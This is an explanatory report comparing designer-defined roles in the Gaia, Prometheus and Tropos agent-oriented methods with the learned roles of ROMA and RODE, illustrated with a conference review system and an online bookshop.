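# Predefined and learned roles in multi-agent systems: Gaia, Prometheus, Tropos and their alternatives

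## What a role is and what the dispute is about

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several programs, called agents, act with some independence and interact with one another. Designers usually divide the work by giving the agents roles, much as a company divides work among its staff. Researchers disagree about where the roles should come from. Software engineers developed methods such as Gaia, Prometheus and Tropos, in which a designer defines the roles before the system runs. Machine learning researchers argue that designers often know too little to do this well and that agents should learn their roles in training.

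### Agents, and methods for designing them

No definition of "agent" is universally accepted. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, gave one that a growing number of researchers found useful: a self-contained computer system, situated in some environment, that can act there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Autonomy separates an agent from an ordinary software object. An object runs any of its public procedures when another part of the program calls it, whereas an agent may carry out a request, refuse it or negotiate over it. In Jennings's example of a factory, every part on the line has an agent that aims to get the part finished, every machine has an agent that aims for high throughput, and the two negotiate over when the machine will work on the part. The usual alternative is a central schedule for the whole day, which goes out of date as soon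 as a machine fails.

In *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge distinguish closed systems, whose designers build all the agents to pursue a common goal, from open systems, where unknown agents come and go and some pursue only their own interests. The first version of Gaia covers only closed, cooperative systems.

An agent-oriented method is a procedure for turning a statement of what a multi-agent system should do into a design that programmers can build. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny presented the first version of Gaia in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* at a conference in May 1999. The journal version, *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, followed in 2000, and Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge (2003) extended the method to open systems. The learning researchers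 cite a 2002 paper for Prometheus and a 2004 paper for Tropos, though descriptions of Tropos had been in print since 2000. Their own two papers, ROMA and RODE, date from 2020, so they raised their objection about two decades after the first of these methods appeared.

### An office and its holder

Wooldridge and his co-authors write that a role is more or less what people mean by an office, such as that of prime minister or attorney general. They use a company as an example. The role of president outlasts any particular president, and whoever holds it has to call the shareholders' meeting every year. One person in a small firm may be both tea maker and mail fetcher, and many people in a larger firm may be salesmen. For each role, a designer using Gaia writes down what its holder must do, what information it may read or change, and how it may interact with other roles.

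A role in this sense is a set of expectations that an agent can fail to meet. In *RAMASD*, a 2002 paper on a partly automatic design method, Karageorgos, Mehandjiev and Thompson say that an agent *owns* a role when it is expected to behave as the role specifies, and *plays* the role when it actually behaves that way.

The learning researchers use the word a little differently. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) defines a role as "a comprehensive pattern of behavior, often specialized in some tasks". Both sides would accept that a role is a pattern of behaviour and responsibility that an agent can take on, and that the role is distinct from the agent. But a president who never calls the meeting still holds the role while neglecting one of its duties. A learned role has no obvious counterpart to that neglected duty, because training ties the role to what the agent does. We can therefore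 check fairly directly whether an agent has kept to its role in a Gaia design, but it is less clear what keeping to a learned role would mean.

### Three decisions

Whether roles should be designed or learned is a question about three separate decisions: which roles exist, what each role contains, and which agent fills it at a given moment. In a company, these correspond to creating a post, writing the job description and appointing someone, and different people may do them at different times.

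In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error. They act and receive a reward, a number that reflects how well things went. Training then adjusts each agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network. Over many rounds, actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together. In the cooperative tasks of ROMA and RODE, they all receive the same reward, which doesn't measure how much each agent contributed to the result.

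Suppose three robots have to keep an office supplied with tea and bring round the mail. If they train, their shared reward goes up with every letter delivered and down with every minute that the teapot stands empty. Each of the three decisions could then fall to a designer, to training, or to the robots themselves while they work:

| Decision | By a designer | By training | By the agents at run time |
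|---|---|---|---|
| Which roles exist | The specification lists "tea maker" and "mail fetcher". | The robots start without named jobs, and training leaves them with two habits of work, one for each floor. | The lift breaks, and the robots agree that one of them should wait upstairs and take over deliveries there. |
| What a role contains | The specification has the tea maker refill the pot whenever it is empty. | The designer only names the role; the robot learns from the reward when a refill is worth the trip. | The robot that takes on the tea writes its own list of duties. |
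| Who fills it | Robot 1 always makes the tea. | A trained network hands out the roles according to where each robot is. | The robots bid for the job, and the one nearest the kitchen gets it. |

Real systems combine features from different columns. *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) learns what each role may do and which agent takes it, but the number of roles is set by hand. In RAMASD, a designer writes the roles and the rules about which of them may go together, and a software tool allocates the roles to agents before the system runs. The designer can accept the result, or change the roles and run the tool again. RAMASD therefore automates the third decision without learning.

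Decisions at run time need no learning either. Karageorgos and colleagues describe a scheme from 1992 that begins with a single agent. An agent splits in two when it has too much work, and two agents merge when communicating takes them too much effort. Karageorgos and colleagues also note that agents that keep reorganising use computing resources and have to exchange many messages, and that the system's performance may drop or become hard to predict while a change is still spreading through it. Designing the organisation once, in advance, avoids these problems.

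So evidence about one decision does not carry over to the others. If a team does better once its robots can swap roles, that counts against fixed role assignments but does not show that the roles were badly defined.

### The case for designing roles

The main argument for designed roles is that they make a complicated system easier to build. Zambonelli and colleagues give the example of a factory line that paints metal goods, where one agent controls the spraying, another the heat treatment and another the cooling. Each agent is responsible for its own stage and contains most of what it needs for the job, so the parts of the system depend less on one another. A designer can work on the heat treatment without thinking much about the spraying. The learning researchers agree with this argument, and the ROMA paper also credits role-based methods with reducing the complexity of design.

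Designed roles also let people reuse knowledge from human organisations. A multi-agent system often supports an existing organisation, whose jobs have names and settled duties, and a design that follows those jobs stays close to the organisation's work. Zambonelli and his co-authors also hoped designers could pick from catalogues of common structures, such as the pipeline or the hierarchy. They did not want designers to copy the organisation chart blindly, because the real organisation may be badly arranged, and the considerations of efficiency that shaped it may not apply to software.

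A written role also lets people check an agent's behaviour. Wooldridge and his co-authors give the example of a duty to keep a reactor's temperature between 0 and 100 at all times, which an engineer can test for. Written roles can also rule out bad combinations of roles. In an example from Karageorgos and colleagues, nobody should be examiner and student at once. This matters more with agents than with ordinary programs, because agents decide for themselves whom to deal with and when. Jennings counts the resulting unpredictability among the main drawbacks of using agents. He writes that designers can reduce it with interaction rules that they can analyse formally, with rigid organisational structures fixed in advance, or with limits on what the agents may do together, but that all of these restrictions also limit the power of the approach.

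The case is plausible, but in 2000 it rested on argument and experience. Jennings admits that no quantitative data showed agent-based methods to give better productivity or reliability than others, and he notes that rival software engineering methods lacked such data too. The claim about checking is also somewhat too strong. The first Gaia paper leaves a precise formal meaning for its concepts to future work, and Karageorgos and colleagues complain that informal methods, among which they count Gaia and Tropos, offer no way to verify a designer's decisions. A written duty makes it possible to check an agent but does not prove that the finished agent will do its duty.

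### The objection

Learning researchers also like roles, for a similar reason. When several agents train together, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations at every step, and ten such agents have ten billion. One common shortcut is to train a single policy that all the agents share. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with this in the ROMA paper, using Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin takes up to eighteen different tasks. A single policy would have to master all of them. Training a separate policy for every worker would be wasteful, since some workers do similar tasks at times. Roles are a compromise in which agents with similar work share what they learn.

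The ROMA and RODE papers, which share a first author, object to having a designer write the roles beforehand. The ROMA paper says that Gaia, Prometheus, Tropos and similar methods are "designed for tasks with a clear structure" and therefore tend to use predefined roles and responsibilities. It argues that fixing responsibilities from prior knowledge keeps a system from being "dynamic and adaptive to uncertain environments". The RODE paper adds that predefinition "requires prior knowledge that might not be available in practice". Its introduction says that predefined roles may keep learning methods from transferring to different environments. An appendix grants that they can be efficient where a task has a clear structure, but says without qualification that predefinition "hurts generalization".

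These are three separate complaints about predefined roles, and any of them can be true without the others. The designer may not know enough to write good roles, the roles may start out good but stop fitting when the world changes, or they may suit one task and be useless for the next. The first complaint seems hard to dispute when nobody understands the task yet, but it is weak when an organisation has done the same work for years. The other two are about how systems behave, so they can be settled only by observing systems in use.

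Both papers give software engineering as their example of a clearly structured task, citing Tropos. This example is also puzzling, because software engineering is what designers do when they use these methods. The agents they build do other things, such as preparing price quotes for British Telecom customers in the first Gaia paper's case study. Designers can therefore follow an orderly method even when the agents' task is not clearly structured.

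This description comes from objectors who did not try the methods. Both papers compare their algorithms with other learning algorithms in small battles from the computer game StarCraft II. Neither compares learned roles with roles that a designer wrote using Gaia, Prometheus or Tropos. The experiments can show that learned roles help a learning system. To find out whether designed roles adapt badly, we can look at the methods' own papers and the systems people built with them.

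Gaia's designers had already made some of the objectors' points. The first Gaia paper limits the method to systems of fewer than a hundred agents without true conflict, and it names open systems, perhaps the most important application, as the main gap. In *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Internet Applications*, Zambonelli, Jennings and colleagues state that the original Gaia is unsuitable for the internet because it assumes that designers know all the components in advance. The paper on organisational abstractions goes further and warns that settling on a structure too early "may prevent subsequent optimization and change".

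The two camps disagree about the remedy. Zambonelli and his co-authors want the designer to collect the requirements and the rules that any organisation would have to respect before choosing a structure, and to complete the roles only after that. If circumstances change, the designer can go back to the same requirements and choose again. *Dealing with Adaptive Multi-agent Organizations in the Gaia Methodology*, a paper from a 2005 workshop on agent-oriented software engineering, addresses changes that become necessary after a system has gone into service, including those that affect the whole design. ROMA and RODE are attempts to have the agents adjust without waiting for a designer.

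## Gaia and the conference review system

A designer who uses Gaia fills in a standard form, the role schema, for every role in the system. The forms are short, so it is easy to see what a predefined role contains and what a designer must know to write one. Gaia's designers used the same example, software that supports paper reviewing for a scientific conference, to explain the first version of Gaia, to show where that version fell short, and later to show how a designer could deal with change.

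### The role schema

Wooldridge and colleagues introduce the form with the role CoffeeFiller, whose holder keeps a coffee pot full for a group of workers. Slightly reworded, the schema looks like this:

```
ROLE SCHEMA:   CoffeeFiller
DESCRIPTION:   Keeps the pot full and tells the workers about fresh coffee
PROTOCOLS:     Fill, InformWorkers, CheckStock, AwaitEmpty
PERMISSIONS:   reads    supplied coffeeMaker   (which machine)
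                        coffeeStatus           (full or empty)
               changes  coffeeStock            (stock level of coffee)
LIVENESS:      CoffeeFiller = (Fill.InformWorkers.CheckStock.AwaitEmpty)^ω
SAFETY:        coffeeStock > 0
```

The description is a sentence or two of plain English. The protocols are the interactions the role takes part in. In this first version, the protocols line also includes steps the agent takes alone, such as waiting for the pot to run empty. Later schemas call these solo steps activities and distinguish them from protocols, which involve another role.

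Permissions cover the information that a role's holder may read, change or generate. The word "supplied" marks a value that the agent receives from outside, here the name of the machine it looks after. In a human organisation, permissions might also include a budget or staff hours. Wooldridge and his co-authors restrict them to information for now and note that designers will eventually need a richer model.

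The last two lines contain the responsibilities. A liveness responsibility is something that the holder must bring about, and a safety responsibility is a condition that it must never allow to fail. Designers write the first kind as an expression built from seven operators:

- `x.y` means x followed by y.
- `x | y` means x or y.
- `x*` means x any number of times, possibly none.
- `x+` means x at least once.
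- `x^ω` means x over and over without end.
- `[x]` means that x is optional.
- `x || y` means x and y interleaved, so that the steps of one may fall between the steps of the other.

Apart from the sign for endless repetition, these are essentially the regular expressions that programmers use to describe patterns in text.

In the CoffeeFiller schema, the equals sign introduces the life cycle of the role. The first dot means that the agent fills the machine before it informs the workers. It then checks the stock and waits until the pot is empty, and the ω outside the brackets makes the whole sequence repeat forever. AwaitEmpty comes last and Fill comes first, so the repetition produces the rule "when the pot is empty, fill it" without a line that states it. The safety line requires the stock of coffee to stay above zero at all times, and this requirement applies indefinitely because the role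 never ends.

Even this small schema has a gap, because no step buys more coffee. CheckStock only compares the stock with some threshold. If filling the machine uses up the stock, an agent could follow the liveness expression exactly and still break the safety condition, unless someone else restocks the cupboard. The schema does not identify who that is, so a designer would have to notice the problem and add a role or a protocol.

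The schema for the QuoteManager role, from the British Telecom case study, uses more of the operators. This role oversees a customer's request for a price quote. Under its liveness expression, the agent has the customer vetted while it collects the customer's requirements (`||`), and the process then either ends or continues to costing (`|`). Costing means either pricing a standard service or, for a bespoke one, checking that the service is legal while the design department works out the cost. Whichever route the agent takes, the safety conditions forbid a quote for a customer with a bad credit rating or for an illegal service.

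For each protocol, the designer fills in a second, smaller form. It lists the protocol's purpose, the role that starts the interaction, the role that responds, the inputs and outputs, and any processing the initiator does during the interaction. For Fill, the initiator is CoffeeFiller and the responder is CoffeeMachine. The form omits the order of individual messages, which Wooldridge and his co-authors consider premature to specify at this stage. For an auction, it would name sellers and bidders but not the possible sequences of prices and bids.

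### Designing the conference

Gaia has two stages. In analysis, the designer works out the roles and their interactions, usually more than once. In design, the designer turns the roles into agents. Zambonelli and colleagues apply both stages to a large conference in their chapter on internet applications. The programme committee, a group of researchers under a chair, decides which papers to accept. The conference receives too many papers for the chair to assign each one personally, so the chair divides them among the committee members, who must each find three referees for every paper in their share.

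| Role | What its holder does | Which agent fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper partitioner | Divides the papers among committee members, for example by expertise or workload | The chair's agent |
| Review allocator | Finds three reviews for each paper in one share and collates them | Each committee member's agent |
| Reviewer | Receives a paper and reviews it by the deadline | Each external referee's agent, and members' agents for papers they review themselves |
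| Review collector | Gathers and ranks all the reviews and decides which papers to accept | The chair's agent |

Zambonelli and his co-authors describe the reviewer role in prose. The reviewer needs permission to read its paper and to write the review form. It receives the paper, reviews it and sends the form back, and its main responsibility is to do so on time. The following schema is this report's own illustration of how a designer could formalize that description, and it also allows the reviewer to decline.

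```
ROLE SCHEMA:   Reviewer                  (author's illustration)
DESCRIPTION:   Reviews one paper and returns the form by the deadline
PROTOCOLS:     ReceivePaper, DeclinePaper, SendReview
ACTIVITIES:    ReviewPaper
PERMISSIONS:   reads    paper, deadline, today
               changes  reviewForm
                        status           (open, declined or returned)
LIVENESS:      Reviewer = ReceivePaper.(DeclinePaper | (ReviewPaper.SendReview))
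SAFETY:        status = open  ⇒  today ≤ deadline
```

The agent receives a paper and either declines it or reviews it and sends the review. The safety line means that if the paper is still open, the deadline has not passed. The expression has no repetition sign because the role covers a single paper, so an agent with four papers plays the role four times. The chair's software could check most of this from a calendar and the messages it receives, but it could not check whether the review is good. An agent that returned an empty form on the due date would satisfy the schema unless the designer specified what counts as a completed form.

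The protocols follow from the division of labour. Zambonelli and his co-authors describe one in which the reviewer (the initiator) checks that the form is correct and sends it back to the review allocator (the responder). The designer also needs protocols for passing a share of the papers to a committee member and returning the collated reviews to the chair.

Design begins with the agent model, which matches roles to types of agent. A designer may put closely related roles into one agent for convenience, or because each extra agent uses memory and processor time. However, an agent with many roles is harder to understand. The designer also records how many agents of each type may run, such as between three and ten agents for vetting customers in the British Telecom design.

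The services model comes next. A service is a coherent block of activity, and the designer lists its inputs, its outputs and the conditions that must hold before and after it. The reviewer needs only one service, which starts when a paper arrives and ends when the completed form goes back. Gaia does not cover how the agent carries out the service. Programmers decide that and can use ordinary methods.

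The acquaintance model is a diagram showing which types of agent send messages to which others. Its main use is to reveal bottlenecks. Zambonelli and his co-authors find none in the conference system, arguing that the software has much the same structure as the real committee. This is a weak reason, since real committees have bottlenecks too. All the reviews in this design end up with the chair's agent, and only an estimate of the traffic could show whether that matters.

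The designer has already settled which roles exist, what they contain and which type of agent fills each one. The only choice left to the running system is which referees review each paper, and the members' agents make it. The designer's decisions require knowing how the committee works, but not knowing anything about the papers.

### What the first version could not handle

The first version of Gaia limits a system to a hundred agents, which fits the large programs its designers had in mind, each with roughly the resources of a Unix process. It also requires that there be no true conflict, meaning that the system has an overall measure of quality to maximise, even if the result isn't the best for each agent. A conference would satisfy this condition if every referee cared only about choosing the best papers.

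Zambonelli and colleagues add that the first version of Gaia assumes a static organisation, in which the number of agents and their relationships do not change while the system runs. They use the conference to show what goes wrong when the designer does not know every agent and protocol in advance, or when agents pursue their own interests.

One of their examples is a referee who already has a personal agent, trusts it and has adjusted it to his habits. He refuses to use the agent that the conference supplies and wants the committee member's agent to deal with his own. In a system designed with the first Gaia, this works only if the personal agent advertises itself and fully complies with protocols that somebody else wrote. The designer also could not model a committee member's agent that contacts an unfamiliar agent to find out what that agent's owner is competent to review.

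Other examples concern self-interest. An author could have his agent take the role of reviewer for his own paper. A referee could collect many papers to influence the programme, or lie to get very few and save work. The method lets designers build systems in which this happens, but it gives them no explicit means of monitoring or controlling such behaviour.

The overloaded referee also shows why a better role schema may not be enough. Committee members choose referees independently, so several of them might each send the same person a reasonable number of papers and together send far too many. A limit on the total applies to the whole committee, and the first version of Gaia has no place to record it. A designer would have to build it into the protocols of the chair, the members and the reviewers, where a later reader might not recognise it as one rule.

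In the same chapter, Zambonelli and his co-authors propose sending all messages through a shared medium that can apply general rules. The medium could connect a committee member's agent to a referee's agent that neither the member nor the designer knew about, and translate between their protocols. It could also detect that a referee is collecting too many papers and exclude that referee's agent from further assignments. The proposal is a sketch, and they write that the resulting method still needs a detailed and formal specification.

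### Rules for the whole organisation

Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge (2003) made organisational ideas of this sort part of Gaia in *Developing multiagent systems*. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli summarise the new version in *Dealing with Adaptive Multi-agent Organizations in the Gaia Methodology*, published in the workshop volume *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering VI* (edited by Müller and Zambonelli). Analysis still produces roles and interactions, but only in preliminary form, and the designer adds two new models. The environment model describes what the agents work on, which for the conference is simply papers as PDF files and review forms as text, perhaps in a shared database. The other model is a list of organisational rules that apply across roles.

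The web page *Gaia Organizational Rules Example* collects several of these rules for the conference, with the 2003 and 2005 papers as its sources:

- `¬(REVIEWER(paper(x)) | AUTHOR(paper(x)))`: nobody may be both reviewer and author of the same paper.
- `REVIEWER(paper(i))^3+`, for every submitted paper i: agents must fill the role of reviewer at least three times for each paper.
- `REVIEWCOLLECTOR → DOPROGRAM`: an agent may take the role of drawing up the programme only after the role of collecting the reviews has had its turn.

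The upright bar means "or" in a liveness expression, but in the first rule it must mean that one agent holds both roles, since otherwise no paper could have an author. The second rule would allow one referee to review the same paper three times, so the page recommends a further rule to prevent this. Designers can also use rules to restrict protocols, for instance by requiring that an agent execute one protocol before another, or only once. Researchers later imposed organisational rules on agents that learn.

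Whether a constraint needs an organisational rule depends on how the designer divides the work among roles. In *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zambonelli and colleagues argue that the ban on reviewing one's own paper is hard to express as a property of any single role. The 2005 workshop paper, however, includes the ban in the schema for one role, ReviewCatcher, whose holder chooses the referees. Before assigning a paper, the holder must make sure that the referee is neither an author nor a member of an author's organisation. This works because only this role assigns papers. If several roles could, the designer would have to repeat the condition in each or state it once as an organisational rule.

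Designers can easily write a condition that is too strong. The safety line of the same schema, for example, also requires every paper to have three referees. Read strictly, a safety condition must hold at all times, so the system would violate this one as soon as the first paper arrived. The designer presumably means that every paper must have three referees by the end of the assignment.

In the 2003 version, designers also explicitly choose the organisation's structure, meaning who reports to whom and how the agents share the work. In the first version, this structure was only implicit in the roles. Designers consider how efficient and simple a structure is, how closely it resembles the real organisation, and how easily it allows agents to enforce the rules.

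These additions remove only some of the earlier limits. A designer can now forbid authors to review their own papers, but the rule protects the conference only if some part of the system enforces it. Rules also apply to whoever takes a role, so the designer no longer has to know each referee's agent individually, though the agent must still be able to follow the conference's protocols. In the 2005 design, ReviewCatcher looks up a referee's expertise in stored records, so it doesn't have to ask an unfamiliar agent what its owner knows about. Dividing a system into sub-organisations makes a large design more manageable, but it doesn't show that Gaia would work for thousands of agents. A running system still does not change its own structure.

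### When the conference outgrows its committee

The workshop paper is about the last of these points. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli take their example from a real conference series on systemics, cybernetics and informatics, ISAS/SCI. It had 55 presented papers in 1995, 248 in 1997, 754 in 1999 and 1,859 in 2001. In 1995, a chair and a small committee handled the reviewing. By 2001, the conference had a general chair, vice-chairs for many special tracks and a committee for each track. The organisers had expected growth, but much less than this. They also learned the number of submissions only a few days before reviewing had to begin.

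Suppose a designer has planned for a small conference. The chair's agent takes the roles of ReviewCatcher and ReviewCollector, and the committee members' agents are reviewers. Then far more papers arrive than expected. The designer adds a vice-chair for each subject area and a new role, ReviewPartitioner. The chair's agent takes this new role, checking the topic of each paper and sending it to the right vice-chair. Each vice-chair's agent now acts as ReviewCatcher and ReviewCollector for its own area. The reviewers' work and the rules about authors and three reviews per paper stay the same.

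The design for the first version of Gaia includes the paper partitioner among the roles from the start, while the new design treats that role as a consequence of the conference's size. Any conference needs reviewers, but only a large one needs somebody to divide the papers by area. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli want designers to keep these two kinds of role separate throughout. The designer can then see which parts to rework when the structure changes.

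*Adaptive organizational changes in agent-oriented methodologies* (Cernuzzi and Zambonelli, 2011) adds the example of a medium-sized conference. Two or three co-chairs first negotiate as equals over who takes which papers, and each then assigns papers to committee members as a single chair would. The designer changes the relationships at the top of the organisation and keeps the hierarchy below.

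They also distinguish adaptable systems, which somebody outside can modify, from adaptive systems, which change themselves. Gaia helps with adaptability. The learning researchers who object to predefined roles want adaptive systems, so the conference example only partly answers their objection. It shows that designed roles can survive a large change in circumstances if a person has time to redesign the organisation around them. A few days may be enough for a conference, but would not be enough for agents whose situation changes from minute to minute.

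The evidence for even this much is thin. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli work through the change on paper. They do not report how long a designer took or compare the effort with a redesign using another method, although designers have built the same kind of conference system with several other methods. Zambonelli is also one of Gaia's inventors. They acknowledge that Gaia offers no specific guidelines for maintaining a system after delivery, and that its sequence of stages, each finished before the next begins, is poorly suited to continual change. The workshop paper describes systems that reorganise themselves as some way off. Six years later, the survey still found no such maintenance guidelines in Gaia.

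### Who owes the review to whom?

Even with its organisational rules, Gaia may be the wrong kind of method for systems that connect independent people and organisations with their own interests. Chopra and Singh (2012) make this argument in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*. Their main example is health care in the United States, where insurers want to keep costs down, hospitals want revenue and patients want short waiting times. They argue that designers of such a system should specify only how the participants interact, not how each one works internally.

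They credit Gaia with distinguishing open systems from closed ones, recognising that agents may represent different parties, and including interactions between roles. But they conclude that the 2003 version violates three of five principles and only partly meets the other two.

Chopra and Singh object that Gaia specifies what happens inside agents. The reviewer's schema contains the sequence ReceivePaper, ReviewPaper, SendReview, and they would leave out ReviewPaper because it concerns only the referee and involves no communication. They also object that Gaia does not define what messages mean. A designer can record that a reviewer sends a form to a committee member, but not what obligation this creates or discharges. The permission to change review forms seems to assume a central store for the forms. Chopra and Singh would instead model the change as a message that contains the review.

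The remaining complaint is that Gaia models the system from a single central viewpoint. The schema has no entry for whether a reviewer who never sends the form is answerable to the committee member who asked for it. The 2003 paper refers to rules that the organisation "should respect and enforce in its global behavior", and Chopra and Singh suspect that all the agents are really answerable to this one organisation. They compare the arrangement to eBay, where a buyer has to pay on time but the seller has no recourse within the system if eBay grants an extension.

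Their alternative is the commitment, which they write as C(x, y, r, u): x commits to y that, if r comes to hold, x will bring about u. In their example, a doctor, Alessia, offers a patient, Bianca, appointments at two and four o'clock. The offer commits Alessia to turn up at whichever time Bianca accepts. Bianca's choice of two o'clock commits her to turn up too, and obliges Alessia to confirm. If Bianca then stays away, it is clear whom she has let down. Applied to the conference, the same notation could express that a referee owes the committee member a review by the deadline once the paper has arrived:

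`C(referee, member, paper received, review returned by deadline)`

The first complaint is fairly easy to answer with the 2003 version. An entry such as ReviewPaper shows that a step exists without showing how the referee reaches a judgement, and Gaia has always left the implementation of services open. A designer who wants to admit personal agents could also delete the step. This would be sensible, because nobody outside the agent can observe whether it has read the paper, so the requirement cannot be used to check its conduct.

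The complaint about meaning is harder to answer. Gaia's form for protocols has entries for the purpose, the participants and the information exchanged, but none for what one party owes another. Organisational rules do not fill this gap because, as Chopra and Singh point out, a rule about order does not determine who is at fault when the order is broken. This does little harm in the conference, where the chair is responsible for both the reviews and the programme, but it would matter if two companies shared the work.

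Chopra and Singh's criticism of the central viewpoint is weaker for a conference than for health care. At a conference, someone has to check that every paper has three reviews, and participants accept the chair's authority to do so. Chopra and Singh would have a participant commit to enforcing this constraint, but that participant would most likely be the chair, so the two designs might not differ much in practice. Their comparison cannot show how much the designs would differ, because it applies principles drawn up for their own approach and does not involve building or running the rival systems. In health care, hospitals and insurers answer to regulators, but no chair hands out their work, so a designer would need a record of who owes what to whom.

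## Prometheus and the online bookshop

Prometheus covers the internal design of agents, which Gaia leaves to programmers, and gives every agent a set of plans that a programmer can turn into code. Padgham and Winikoff, in *Prometheus* (2002), explain the method with an online bookshop that helps customers find books, manages stock and deliveries, and advertises to people according to their interests. They developed the method at RMIT University in Melbourne with Agent Oriented Software, which makes the JACK agent platform. They intended it for industry programmers and undergraduates with no background in agents.

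Plans matter because Prometheus is mainly a method for building belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent stores beliefs about its surroundings and pursues goals by choosing among prewritten plans. Padgham and Winikoff accept that this focus makes Prometheus less useful for other kinds of agent, but they consider its early stages suitable for any multi-agent system.

Prometheus has three phases. In system specification, the designer works out what the system must do. In architectural design, the designer decides which agents it will contain and how they will interact. In detailed design, the designer decides how each agent will do its work. Designers are supposed to go through the phases several times, with more specification in the early rounds and more detailed design in the later ones.

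### What the bookshop has to do

The designer first asks how the system will connect to the world. Incoming information is a percept, and anything the system can do to its surroundings is an action. The bookshop's percepts include customers visiting the site, selecting items and placing orders, and emails from customers, suppliers and delivery services. Its actions are bank transactions, sending email and placing delivery orders. Percepts are raw data and may not matter, whereas an event is something significant that the system may need to react to. For example, a football-playing robot receives a percept whenever it sees the ball, but this is an event only if the ball is somewhere unexpected.

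At the same time, the designer divides the system's work into functionalities, each of which should deal with a single aspect or goal. One of the bookshop's functionalities is the welcomer. Slightly reworded, its descriptor looks like this:

```
FUNCTIONALITY: Welcomer
DESCRIPTION:   Gives each user a customised response at log-in
ACTIONS:       welcome by name, welcome as new user,
               link to the status of existing orders,
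               ask about enjoyment of recent purchases,
               point out special offers that match interests
PERCEPTS:      customer accesses site
DATA READ:     customer information, special offers, customer interactions
DATA WRITTEN:  customer interactions
INTERACTIONS:  none with other functionalities
```

This is close to Gaia's role schema. It shows what the welcomer may do, but it has no life cycle to give the order of those actions and no safety condition to state what the welcomer must never do.

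Scenarios supply some of the order. A scenario is an example of the system at work, written as a sequence of steps. The designer labels each step with the functionality responsible and the data it uses or produces. These labels let the designer compare the documents with one another. If a step had the welcomer reading stock levels, the designer would notice that it contradicts the welcomer's descriptor, which does not include that data.

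Goals played a small part in the 2002 version, and Padgham and Winikoff listed integrating them more clearly as future work. Three years later, *Tool Support for Agent Development using the Prometheus Methodology*, by Padgham, Thangarajah and Winikoff, made goals central. Every scenario now produces a goal of the same name, and the designer finds further goals by asking "how?" and "why?" about each one. A goal may require all of its subgoals or any one of them. To deliver a book, the shop has to pack it and dispatch it, but it can take a payment by either charging a card or accepting a voucher. The designer then groups similar goals into roles, along with the related percepts and actions.

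In the 2005 paper, "role" is the new name for a functionality. In 2002, Padgham and Winikoff had noted that other methods used the word, but they avoided it because it has a "similar, but non-identical, meaning" in discussions of teams of agents. They did not explain the difference, but it probably concerns how an agent comes to have a role. Roles in a team can pass from one member to another, whereas a functionality is part of the system's behaviour that the designer builds permanently into one type of agent. This remained true after the name changed. The designer therefore defines Prometheus roles separately from agents, but agents in the bookshop do not gain or lose roles while the system is running.

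### Which functionalities belong together

The main decision in architectural design is how to group the functionalities into agents. Two functionalities that use the same data or interact heavily probably belong in one agent. Clearly unrelated purposes and the need to run on different hardware are reasons to keep them apart. The designer wants each agent to be coherent, with parts that belong together, and the agents to be loosely coupled, so that they depend little on one another.

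Padgham and Winikoff arrive at four agent types: a shop assistant, a cashier, a warehouse manager and a customer relations agent. The shop assistant combines five functionalities: the visit manager, the welcomer, the query processor, the pro-active helper and the manager of the customer database. The welcomer reads customer information, which is a good reason to group it with the database manager. Its descriptor lists no interactions, so frequent interaction does not justify the grouping.

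The criteria conflict for the cashier. Every sale involves both the shop assistant and the cashier, which favours merging them. But recommending novels has little to do with charging cards, and a shop might well want to keep card details on a separate, better protected machine. The method does not weight these considerations, so the designer has to judge.

As a quick test of coherence, Padgham and Winikoff suggest checking that an agent has a simple descriptive name that covers all its functionalities without an "and". The shop assistant agent passes, although it also runs the customer database, which few human shop assistants do. The test is too easy, however, because an agent called "bookshop" would pass even if it did everything.

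The name also hides a practical problem. The agent descriptor specifies one shop assistant per customer, created when the customer arrives at the site, so 500 customers online would mean 500 copies of the database manager. Each copy may write only to its own customer's profile, but Padgham and Winikoff warn that agents writing to shared data need careful synchronisation, and they often prefer to have a single agent manage the data. By their own advice, the database manager could reasonably have been a fifth agent.

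To judge coupling, the designer draws an acquaintance diagram, as in Gaia, and counts the lines between agents. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible lines among n agents, so the bookshop's four agents could have six. The shop assistant deals with the cashier about payment and with the warehouse manager about prices, availability and shipping. Customer relations presumably has a line to the warehouse manager, because the design includes events for delays and customers have to be told about them. If so, the design has three of the six possible lines, the fewest that can connect four agents.

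With fewer lines, a change to one agent affects fewer others. If the cashier starts to require an extra card number, the designer needs to revise only the shop assistant. With all six lines, the designer would have to check three agents.

But the count is an incomplete measure of coupling. One line can represent one kind of message or a dozen. Two agents with no line between them may still depend on each other through a shared database. The diagram shows types of agent, so 500 shop assistants querying one warehouse manager appear as a single line. Merging all four agents into one would reduce the count to zero, so a designer also needs some test of coherence. Both tests assess the structure of the design, not how well the shop would serve its customers.

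After choosing the agents, the designer works out their messages from the scenarios. When consecutive steps belong to different agents, the first agent has to send the second a message. In the purchase scenario, the customer asks for a book and the shop assistant checks it with the warehouse manager. When the customer decides to buy, the assistant arranges the delivery, has the cashier check the card and places the order. The resulting diagram shows one successful sale. The designer then writes protocols that include every permitted sequence of messages, such as the one in which the bank rejects the card.

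### Choosing a plan at run time

In detailed design, the designer divides each agent into modules called capabilities. The warehouse manager has one for tracking stock, one for ordering books and one for organising deliveries. Capabilities can contain further capabilities, but at the lowest level they consist of plans. For each plan, the designer records the event that triggers it, its steps, the data it uses and a context condition, which states when the plan is suitable.

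When an event occurs, a BDI agent looks for plans with that trigger, discards those whose context conditions are false according to its beliefs, and starts one of the rest. If the plan fails, the agent can try another. A step in a plan may itself be a goal, and the agent selects a plan for it in the same way when it reaches that step.

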